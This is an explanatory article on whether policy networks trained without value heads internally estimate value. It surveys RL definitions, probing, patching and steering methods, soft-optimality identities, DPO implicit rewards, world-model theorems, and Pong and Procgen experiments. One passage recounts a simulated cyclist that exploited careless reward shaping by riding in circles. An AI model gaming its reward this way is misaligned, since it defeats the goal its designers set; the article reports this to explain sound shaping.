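# Do policy networks without value heads internally estimate value?

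## Policies, values and how to look for one inside the other

A policy network is a neural network that takes in a situation, such as a board position, a camera image or a written prompt, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. Chess programs, robot controllers and chatbots use policy networks. A value estimate is a number for how well things are likely to turn out from the present situation. Engineers often train one network to produce both, but they train some networks only to choose actions.

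Researchers want to know whether a network trained only to act also forecasts, somewhere in its intermediate calculations, how well it will do, and whether it works out later moves before choosing the present one. If a robot's controller already holds an estimate of its chances, an engineer could read it off and stop the robot before it fails. Knowing this would also help explain how the network picks actions, since a network that weighs outcomes may behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations from one that matches patterns to moves. Much of the evidence people cite comes from networks that designers did train to forecast, so it matters how each network was trained.

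### Four quantities in one position

For example, a policy network might play a board game in which a win counts 1 and a loss counts 0. In a position with three legal moves, it plays each move with the probability in the table below. If it then plays on to the end against a fixed opponent, it wins 80 per cent of games after move A, 50 per cent after B and 10 per cent after C.

| Move | Probability of playing it | Action value | Advantage |
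|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.57 |

The winning rates are action values. An action value, Q(s,a), is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s, with the policy making every later choice. The state value, V(s), is the expected future reward before the network has picked its move, so it is the average of the action values weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

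V(s) = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.67

The advantage of a move is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better the move is than the policy's average. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines these terms more generally, so that reward can arrive at every step and a discount factor just below 1 shrinks later rewards.

A value depends on the policy as well as the position. If the network always played A in this position, the state value would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 with the board unchanged. Anyone looking for "the value" inside a network therefore has to specify which policy's value they mean. A network could also get all three probabilities right without representing 0.67 anywhere, because choosing a move only requires comparing moves.

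### Why designers add a value head

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that combined the two networks into one. A single stack of layers, called the trunk, processes the board and feeds two small sets of output layers, called heads. The policy head outputs move probabilities, and the value head estimates the outcome of the game.

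AlphaGo Zero needs the value head for its search. Before each real move, it simulates many lines of play, 1,600 per move during training, and builds a tree of positions. When a line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates that position's value once. The search then scores each candidate move by averaging the estimates for all the positions beneath it, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end of the game. Search makes the program much stronger. The network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, while the full program reached 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

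Both heads learn together, from a single error measure:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value head's forecast of it, so the first term is the value loss. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards the probabilities, π, that the search produced. The last term discourages large weights.

Value predictors are also used in reinforcement learning without search. In a policy-gradient method, the network tries actions, collects a reward and then raises the probability of actions that led to reward. The result of a single game is a noisy guide to how good a move is. Move C in the table is bad but wins one game in ten, and a rule that only reinforced wins would strengthen C after each win. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually V(s), from the result. With a baseline of 0.67, a win counts as +0.33 and a loss as −0.67, so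 C's usual result, a loss, lowers its probability.

This subtraction does not bias the learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the short proof: for any baseline b(s) that depends only on the situation,

Σₐ b(s) ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's effects on the different actions cancel out on average. The baseline therefore makes the learning updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Engineers call a value predictor used as a baseline a critic. They need it only during training and can discard it afterwards.

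### Three ways to train a policy

The significance of finding a value estimate inside a policy network depends on whether gradients from a value loss ever updated the layers being studied.

Some policies are trained without a value loss. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded examples. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output motor actions, learn largely in this way. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* that the imitation loss contains no term for reward, progress or success. The recorded actions may still come from an expert who weighed outcomes carefully, in which case the policy learns to copy choices based on evaluations it never sees.

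Reinforcement learning can also do without a critic. A language model's critic is usually about as large as the model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that it roughly doubles the memory needed for training and adds its own instabilities. The popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If three answers out of eight are correct, the baseline is 0.375, so each correct answer counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, before any rescaling. The policy still learns from the reward, but no layer is trained to predict it.

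A second arrangement puts the critic in a separate network. *T1* (2026), which trains a language-model agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, uses a critic with the same architecture as the policy, except that its output layer produces a single number instead of predicting words. Each network has 122 billion parameters. The value loss changes only the critic's weights, but the critic's forecasts still scale the policy's updates. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate critic can bias what the policy learns and what data it collects. This influence doesn't require the policy to store a forecast itself. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Its policy only needs to distinguish parts to accept from parts to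 reject, whereas a forecast of total reward also depends on how many parts are still to come.

In the remaining arrangement, used in AlphaGo Zero, the policy and value heads share a trunk. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) explain in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that features trained by one objective can help the other, but the two objectives can also interfere. When Silver and colleagues compared separate and combined networks on the same Go data, combining them slightly lowered move prediction accuracy, reduced value error and added about 600 Elo points. They attributed the improvement mainly to the trunk having to learn a common representation for both objectives.

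A shared trunk makes it hard to tell whether value arises by itself. The value head is only a few layers deep and its only input is the trunk's output, so training pushes the trunk to represent whatever the value prediction requires. Any value information found in the trunk is therefore a product of the value loss. Researchers can test whether value arises without its own training signal only when there is no value loss, or when the value loss updates only a separate critic. The term "policy-only network" covers both cases. Shared trunks are still useful for studying whether the policy head uses the value information in the trunk.

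An architecture diagram does not always show which case applies. Phasic Policy Gradient uses one network for the policy and another for the value function, so the two seem separate. But Cobbe and colleagues also gave the policy network an auxiliary value head and periodically trained it on value error through all the policy's layers, in order to transfer useful features to the policy network. They also built a one-network version that blocks the value corrections at the last shared layer while the policy trains, then lets them through in the auxiliary phase. If they had blocked the corrections in both phases, the value head would have done little more than read features from layers trained only for the policy.

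### Instruments for looking inside

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on numbers called activations. All the methods below either read activations or change them.

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. To look for value, a researcher runs the network on many situations whose outcome is known, records the activations h at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the outcome from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, which is written w·h + b. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations along which the predicted quantity grows. Zhang and colleagues label the moments of a successful robot attempt with a number that rises to 1 at the end, and label every moment of a failed attempt 0. They call what their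 probes recover "value-like" because these labels record how attempts ended, which may not match the expected reward under any one policy. A value-like signal is any information in the activations that predicts eventual success, whether or not the network uses it.

One reason to keep probes simple is that a complex probe may calculate the quantity itself from other information. Its success would then show only that the quantity can be computed from the activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, so, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, its failure does not prove that the information is absent.

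Activation patching tests whether a component of a network causally affects its output. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) run a network on a chess position and on a slightly altered version of it. They then copy the activations of one component, such as one square in one layer, from the altered run into the original run and let the run continue. If the choice of move changes a great deal, the component carried information that differed between the positions and that the output depended on. The test can only detect information that the alteration changes. If the two positions have little in common, almost every activation differs, and a patch can't isolate the effect of any particular difference between them.

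Ablation removes a component instead, usually by setting it to zero. A researcher can also remove just the direction that a probe found:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting a direction makes the network play worse, the information along it probably mattered, although the deletion may have damaged something else that shared the direction. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. The central warning of *Refit the Probe* (2026) is that deleting a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. A more thorough procedure is to fit a new probe after each deletion and delete what it finds, until no linear probe can recover the quantity.

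Steering adds a direction to the activations. Suppose a probe reads a winning chance of 0.4 and the researcher wants the network to proceed as if it were 0.9. The edit

h′ = h + (0.5 / ‖w‖²) w

raises the probe's reading by exactly 0.5. A mere change in behaviour proves little, since a hard enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, set a stricter standard: the steered actions should resemble those the network produces when its real input has the higher value.

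The logit lens passes the activations of a middle layer directly to the network's final output head, skipping the remaining layers. Applied to each layer of a policy network, it shows which move the network would choose if the calculation stopped there, and so how the choice develops. Early layers may encode information in a form that the final head cannot read, so a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer. If the policy shares its trunk with a value head, the same method works with that head. A policy-only network has no value head, which is why the search for value in such networks relies so heavily on probes.

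### What a probe has to beat

A probe's raw accuracy means little by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights. This is possible because a random layer scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. A chess position, for example, shows which side has more pieces whether or not the network is trained. The baseline is therefore the accuracy of the same probe fitted to an untrained copy of the network.

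Shuffling the labels helps detect a probe that merely memorises. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a version of this check for language models, in which the probe must learn randomly assigned labels. A good probe has high selectivity, meaning that it scores much better on the real labels than on the random ones. *Refit the Probe* reports a clean result on a parity task, where the answer is whether a count is odd or even. Probes reached at least 99.97 per cent accuracy with the true labels, but their average accuracy stayed at chance level, between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, after the labels were shuffled.

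Neither check reveals whether a probe relies on a shortcut. Some robot tasks are easier than others, so a probe can predict success by recognising the task. Late moments in a recording also differ from early ones, so it can use the elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of model to the task and elapsed time alone, and to the robot's joint and gripper readings, and tested whether the network's activations gave better predictions. They also compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, where neither shortcut helps to identify the better moment. In chess, the obvious baseline is the material count. If a probe predicts winning chances no better than the material count does, it hasn't found anything that should be called value.

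Finally, the test examples have to differ enough from the probe's training examples. Neighbouring positions in one game look alike and share a result, so if positions are split at random, the probe can score well by recognising the game. Each game or recording must therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Holding out entire tasks is a harder test, and shows whether the probe has learned something about success in general or a separate cue for each task.

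### Readable, used, or computed

If a probe passes all of these tests, value can be decoded from the network. That is the weakest of three possible claims. A stronger claim is that the network's choices depend on this information. The strongest is that the network computes it as an evaluation, meaning an estimate of how things will turn out that it forms in order to choose an action.

A probe can decode information from activations that the network's output does not depend on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in networks that count the objects in a picture, which they process as a set of patches. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer, presumably because the parts of the network that produce the answer had already collected the count. In the middle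 layers, replacing the activations of the object patches changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. A researcher using only probes would have identified the wrong layer as the important one.

The same thing can easily happen in a policy. A camera image in which the plate is nearly on the stove predicts success, and the activations may preserve that information through many layers that don't use it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found such a case in a robot policy, whose progress through its task they could read but not steer. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

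A policy can depend on an internal signal that is not an evaluation. Imagine a chess policy that counts material and plays more cautiously when it is ahead. A researcher could decode the count, use it to predict who will win, and change the policy's moves by editing it, but the count is still a fact about the present board. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because evaluations can consist of such facts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish scored a position by a weighted sum of handcrafted features, including material and king safety. Researchers could distinguish an evaluation from one of its ingredients by testing positions where the two differ. When a player gives up the queen to force checkmate, for example, the material count falls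 and the winning chance rises. It would be hard to describe a signal as anything except an evaluation if it followed the winning chance in such positions, put different kinds of advantage on one scale, and made a move more likely when a researcher raised the signal for the position that move leads to. Few experiments test all three properties at once.

### Value without plans, and plans without value

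Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. It is often discussed alongside value and easily confused with it, but a network can have either without the other. Stockfish's weighted sum scores a position without considering any moves. A person following directions to a railway station may know the next three turns without knowing how likely they are to catch the train. A policy could likewise represent the move it will make two turns from now, and choose its present move to prepare for it, without internally estimating how the game will end.

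Search ties policy and value more closely together. Jenner and colleagues use "search" only for look-ahead that compares several lines of play, and a network that compares lines needs some way to rank them. It need not rank them by winning probability, since checking whether a line ends in mate would be enough, but whatever it uses serves as an evaluation. Evidence that a policy network searches is therefore also evidence about value, while evidence that it looks ahead along a single line may not be.

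## What a policy implies about value, and what it can leave out

A policy's action probabilities carry some information about value, even if nobody trained the network to predict it. For one well-studied kind of policy, the relation between action probabilities and value is exact.

### What one position reveals

A policy that always plays the best move reveals only which move that is. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead reward the policy for staying somewhat random, which helps it explore. They maximise expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The temperature, τ, sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. A policy that reaches the maximum is called soft-optimal.

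Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the form of such a policy. With a plain entropy bonus, their argument comes to this: for any policy π in situation s,

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + τ H(π) = V(s) − τ KL(π ‖ π*)

where V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ). H is the entropy. KL measures how far π is from π*, and it is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The left side is therefore largest when π = π*, and taking logarithms gives

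τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right side is the advantage, so the policy's output in one situation determines how the actions compare, but not how good the situation is. The table shows two positions with two legal moves each and τ = 0.05.

| | Winning position | Losing position |
|---|---|---|
| Action value of move A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Action value of move B | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| State value, with bonus | 0.966 | 0.116 |
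| Advantage of A | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Advantage of B | −0.066 | −0.066 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability of B | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Both advantages are negative because this version of the state value counts the randomness bonus as well as the reward. Someone who knows τ can work out from the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 that A is worth 0.05 more than B, but not whether the player is winning or losing. A network that only has to output these probabilities could treat the two positions alike.

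### Adding up a whole path

The policy's outputs in many situations reveal more than its output in one. In a single-agent task where every action has one definite result and later rewards count in full, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the next situation, s′. The identity becomes

τ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Along a path from s₀ to the end of the task, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and since nothing is left to gain at the end,

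V(s₀) = Σ r − τ Σ log π

For example, an agent in a small maze can turn left at the first junction for a reward of 0.5, or turn right towards a second junction, where one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. With τ = 0.25, the soft-optimal policy turns right with probability 0.883 and then takes the rewarded exit with probability 0.982.

| Path | Reward | Step probabilities | −τ Σ log π | Sum |
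|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then the paying exit | 1 | 0.883, 0.982 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Right, then the empty exit | 0 | 0.883, 0.018 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Every path gives the same value for the first junction, even the path with no reward, because the low probability of taking a bad path exactly offsets its poor reward. But to calculate this value, someone has to run the network at each junction, know the rewards and do the addition. At the first junction, the network only has to output the probabilities 0.883 and 0.117. The policy as a whole implies a value of 1.04, but no single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) needs to compute it.

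If actions have random results, V(s′) becomes an average and one path is no longer enough. A fixed opponent's replies count as random results. An observer who knows the probabilities of all the results can still solve the equations for all situations together. Real networks are also only roughly soft-optimal, so the calculation gives an approximation at best.

### When the rewards are unknown

Without the rewards, value cannot be calculated from a policy, because many different rewards produce the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learning agent. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which careless shaping went wrong. The experimenters rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards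 a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and his co-authors fix this by choosing any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the cyclist then loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in, so circling earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that this change never affects which policies are optimal. It does change the values, from V to V − Φ. Klassen notes that choosing Φ = V makes the best achievable value zero in every situation, while the same actions remain optimal.

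Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a corresponding result for soft-optimal policies. Take any such policy and any function v of the situation. The reward

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its state value. A simple count explains why. With n situations and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each situation sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per situation, which is the state value. In the maze, an observer could set v to zero and suppose that turning right costs 0.03, turning left 0.54, the first exit almost nothing and the second 1.00. An agent facing those costs would behave exactly as before, with a value of zero at both junctions.

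Extra knowledge narrows the range of rewards and values that could explain a policy. Cao and colleagues show that observing soft-optimal behaviour for the same rewards under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to a constant. In a puzzle that gives no reward before the end, r is zero at each earlier step, so the log-probabilities give the change in value from one situation to the next, and the final reward sets the absolute level of value. Researchers who study game-playing networks usually know the reward rules. For a language model trained to imitate human text, nobody can write down the rewards that the writers of that text were pursuing.

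### What training requires of the policy

Training might lead a network to store V even when an observer cannot recover V from its policy, but policy-gradient training does not directly train the network to do so. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, adding the same constant to every action value in a situation leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does.

If the policy turns a score for each move into probabilities, the average reward-driven update to the score of move a is proportional to π(a) × (Q(a) − Σ π Q). In both the winning and the losing position in the first table, this is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.05, or about 0.01, for move A, and move B's score falls by the same amount. A separate critic or a group average can supply the baseline that steadies training, so the policy network does not have to represent V.

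One result might seem to contradict this. Soft Q-learning trains a network to predict action values and derives a soft-optimal policy from the predictions. Schulman and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a policy-gradient method, which could suggest that policy gradients secretly learn values. To see what the equivalence involves, write the network's predicted action value as V + τ log π (again with a plain entropy bonus) and differentiate its squared prediction error. The gradient splits into two parts:

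gradient of the Q error = −τ × (policy gradient) + (gradient of the V error)

Soft Q-learning is equivalent to a policy gradient combined with a value loss, as in standard actor-critic methods. Without the value loss, the policy gradient cannot determine a constant added to all the action values, as *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) also points out. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to expect a policy-only network to estimate V.

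Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that training without a critic still involves value in another form. During training, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each activation would change the objective. In an idealised task where situations and actions vary smoothly, this backward signal is the rate at which future reward changes as the situation changes, and its average is the slope of V.

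Language models choose discrete tokens (words or word fragments), and the backward calculation cannot pass through these choices. It can still reach earlier positions through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a limit on the error from this missing path, and the limit tightens as the model's choices become more certain. If their approximation holds, it would help explain why GRPO works on long answers even though it usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

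The hypothesis is about training signals. The slope of a value function V doesn't determine its level, since V and V + 10 have the same slope everywhere. The backward signal also depends on rewards for answers the model has already finished, and it doesn't exist when a deployed model runs forward to produce text. Training with these signals might leave value-like information in the activations, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it does.

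### Language-model logits as action values

The identity applies to language models. A model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Each action has only one possible result, which is the text with that token added. They show that the logits of any language model are the soft-optimal action values for some reward.

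The result applies to any model, including one with random weights, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned to evaluate anything. Adding the same number to every logit shifts all the supposed action values without changing the probabilities, so a training loss that depends only on the probabilities doesn't determine that number.

Rafailov and his co-authors were mainly interested in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. DPO uses an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this training and β acts as the temperature. As in the maze, the true rewards summed over an answer equal the value of the prompt plus the sum of the tokens' implicit rewards. Both answers start from the same prompt, so its value cancels when DPO compares them. DPO can therefore teach a model which answer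 is better without teaching it whether it is likely to answer the prompt well.

Relative judgements of this kind can still be detailed. In one of a few illustrative examples, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters identified the altered words, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole answers. They also tested beam search, which keeps several probable partial answers instead of one. Keeping five raised the model's win rate against reference summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, but keeping more made the answers longer and worse.

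Implicit rewards have a clear weakness as general judges of quality. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's activations with an added linear head. The researchers trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit models were usually less accurate at ranking new answers, both when the answers resembled the training data and when the researchers had paraphrased or translated them. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better.

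Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may not raise that of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it. They also tested whether implicit models do badly because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to identify routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit ones, but never generated a correct route.

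The reward loss trained every layer of the explicit models as well as the head, so their accuracy shows what a network can store when it is trained to evaluate. It doesn't show that a policy's activations hold a better evaluation than its probabilities do. To test that in models trained without a critic, researchers have to probe the activations.

### Do capable agents need a world model?

A different argument starts from what an agent can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. "World model" here means a set of estimates of P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. People also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for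 Generalist Agents* (2026) observes.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as well as a situation. For every goal made of up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many situations, the agent can observe them fully, and it can get from any one to any other. Under these conditions, an observer can recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

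√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.35, which the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can step left first and have the door open at most k times in 20 presses, or step right first and have it open more than k times. At k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.42, so a perfect agent steps right. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.60, so it steps left. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is around 6/20 or 7/20.

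Each choice compares two chances of success, which are action values for that goal. The agent has to get the comparison right, but its first step alone doesn't reveal either chance. An observer who recovers the whole world model can then calculate the state value for any goal by planning. As in the maze, someone other than the agent calculates the value from the policy. Richens and his co-authors acknowledge that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan.

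The theorem also requires an agent with many goals, so it does not apply to a network whose only goal is to win at chess. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals about the very next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. In practice, the transition probabilities can sometimes be recovered even when the theorem's conditions are not fully met. In a random environment with 20 situations and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

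Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their situation. In one extreme case, every situation looks the same to the agent. It can compare the two chances once, make the right first choice and then act at random for as long as necessary. Cifuentes notes that it may achieve its goal without knowing it. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's demands perfectly without keeping a running estimate of how well it is doing.

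### Why a policy might represent value anyway

A policy network could still represent value despite these results, and there are reasons to expect that some do. The easiest way to compare moves may be to score each one separately. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 produce the same probabilities as 0.05 and 0, because only the difference between them matters. Keeping the shared 0.90 therefore neither helps nor hurts the policy, so an estimate of the state's value could remain as a by-product of ranking the moves.

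Good play may also depend on how far ahead either player is. The table at the start used equal gaps between the moves in both positions, but winning chances usually change less when a game is nearly decided. Suppose they follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and a good move improves the position by one unit. In an even game, the move might raise the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.73, and in a nearly won game from 0.982 to 0.993. With τ = 0.05, the soft-optimal policy plays the good move with probability 0.99 in the even game but only 0.56 in the nearly won one. A network has to distinguish the two games to get these probabilities right, but it would not need the full value, because the probability is also 0.56 in a nearly lost game.

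An estimate of which side is winning can help a network trained to predict human moves, because a player who is ahead may exchange pieces to simplify the game, while one who is behind may take risks.

The features that help a network rank moves may also predict results. In chess, for example, an exposed king makes defensive moves more urgent and defeat more likely. If the network represents king safety, material and threats to choose a move, a probe can combine them to predict the result, even if the network never does so itself.

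## Agents whose policy and value networks are separate

Several groups have studied policy networks trained alongside a separate critic. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates in agents that play Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles to return a ball and score when the opponent misses.

The researchers trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents learned by playing against themselves and later also against earlier versions of themselves. The agent they studied most has one image-processing network for choosing actions and another for estimating value. The first was trained without a value loss, so it is a policy-only network.

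### A probe without labels

Most probes need labels, such as the result of each game. Dumas and colleagues also built an unsupervised probe, which relies on a relation that value has to satisfy. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth +0.6 to the left player is worth −0.6 to the right player. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, by team member Hänni, had described the general idea of writing down the relations that characterise a concept and then searching the activations for something that obeys them.

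The researchers let two agents play and recorded each moment from both sides, giving a pair of inputs, s and s′. The game software mirrors the picture for the right-hand player, so one network can process both views. The researchers then took the activations for both views at one layer and trained a probe f, with outputs meant to lie between −1 and 1, to minimise

L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

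The first term is zero when the probe gives the two views opposite values. A probe that always output 0 would also make this term zero, so the second term, weighted by α, penalises outputs near 0.

The method recovered value from late layers of the value network, at least with some versions of the second term. In the policy network, the probe learned which side the ball was on or approaching. Changing α made little difference.

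The formula helps explain this failure. Suppose f is +1 when the ball is in the opponent's half and −1 when it is in the player's own half. The two views then always get opposite values of magnitude 1, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. A correct value estimate usually has a higher loss for any positive α. For example, if a position is worth 0.2 to one player and −0.2 to the other, the first term is zero but the second is 2α × 0.8², or 1.28α. The formula also gives f and −f the same loss, so even when a probe succeeds, identifying which sign means winning requires further information.

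Contrast-consistent search, the language-model method that the Pong team adapted, pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for this method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*: for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss by tracking that property.

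Farquhar and colleagues also added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them perfectly identified which word had been added. They concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. The most prominent feature in the Pong policy seems to be the ball.

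Removing the ball's position and direction from the activations before training might help, but Dumas and colleagues did not thoroughly test their attempt at this. A later paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), averages the activations of each pair, groups similar pairs and rescales each group separately, so that features shared by both members of a pair interfere less with the probe. This may not solve the problem either, because the ball's side, like value, reverses between the two views. It would therefore largely cancel in the average and remain after the rescaling.

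### What the labelled probe adds

Dumas and colleagues also trained supervised probes, using the value head's outputs as labels, and these did recover value from the policy network. But the value head rated most game states as about even until the ball had passed the agent's paddle. The labels therefore mainly recorded whether the agent had already lost the point, which a probe could compute from the ball and paddle positions that a network needs to play Pong at all.

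The researchers call the project an initial exploration and say they did not measure how closely their probes matched the true returns or the critic's estimates. They also report no comparison with an untrained network. Their result is weak evidence that value can be decoded from the policy network, and it is not evidence about whether the network computes or uses value.

A more informative test would compare positions in which the ball is on the same side and moving in the same direction. A reader of the post suggested editing the game so that the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances. A probe for expected reward should respond to that distance, while a detector of the ball's side should not.

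The team also planned to train probes on actual rewards, test them on new games and use their estimates to choose actions, but never did so. The same reader objected that using true rewards would be "cheating". They suggested looking at how a feature affects behaviour instead, but noted that this makes it hard to separate what happens in the game from what the agent expected.

### Why separation can help a policy generalise

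Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two networks to help agents cope with new situations, whereas earlier researchers had done so to help agents learn from less experience. They argued that estimating value takes more information than choosing actions. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels.

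In the Procgen game Ninja, two levels can begin with the same arrangement of objects in front of different backgrounds. The agent should move right in both, but one takes 24 steps to finish and the other takes 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

The opening screen doesn't show how long a level is, so a value head can predict each level's value accurately from that screen only by memorising the levels, for instance by associating a black background with a higher value. If the policy shares a trunk with the value head, it may come to depend on the background too. Raileanu and Fergus found that agents with a shared trunk did better on new levels when they had trained on more levels, even though their value errors were larger.

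Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that simply separating the networks made PPO learn Procgen games much worse than it did with a shared network. Raileanu and Fergus attributed this to the policy network having only its own sparse, noisy training signal, without the value loss that helps a network learn useful features of the images.

They therefore gave the policy network the additional task of predicting advantages rather than value, and calculated those advantages with the help of a separate value network. An advantage compares actions within one situation, so it should depend less on the length of the level than value does. Their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), scored 62 per cent higher than PPO on new levels. A version that trained the policy network to predict value instead did worse on the four games they compared.

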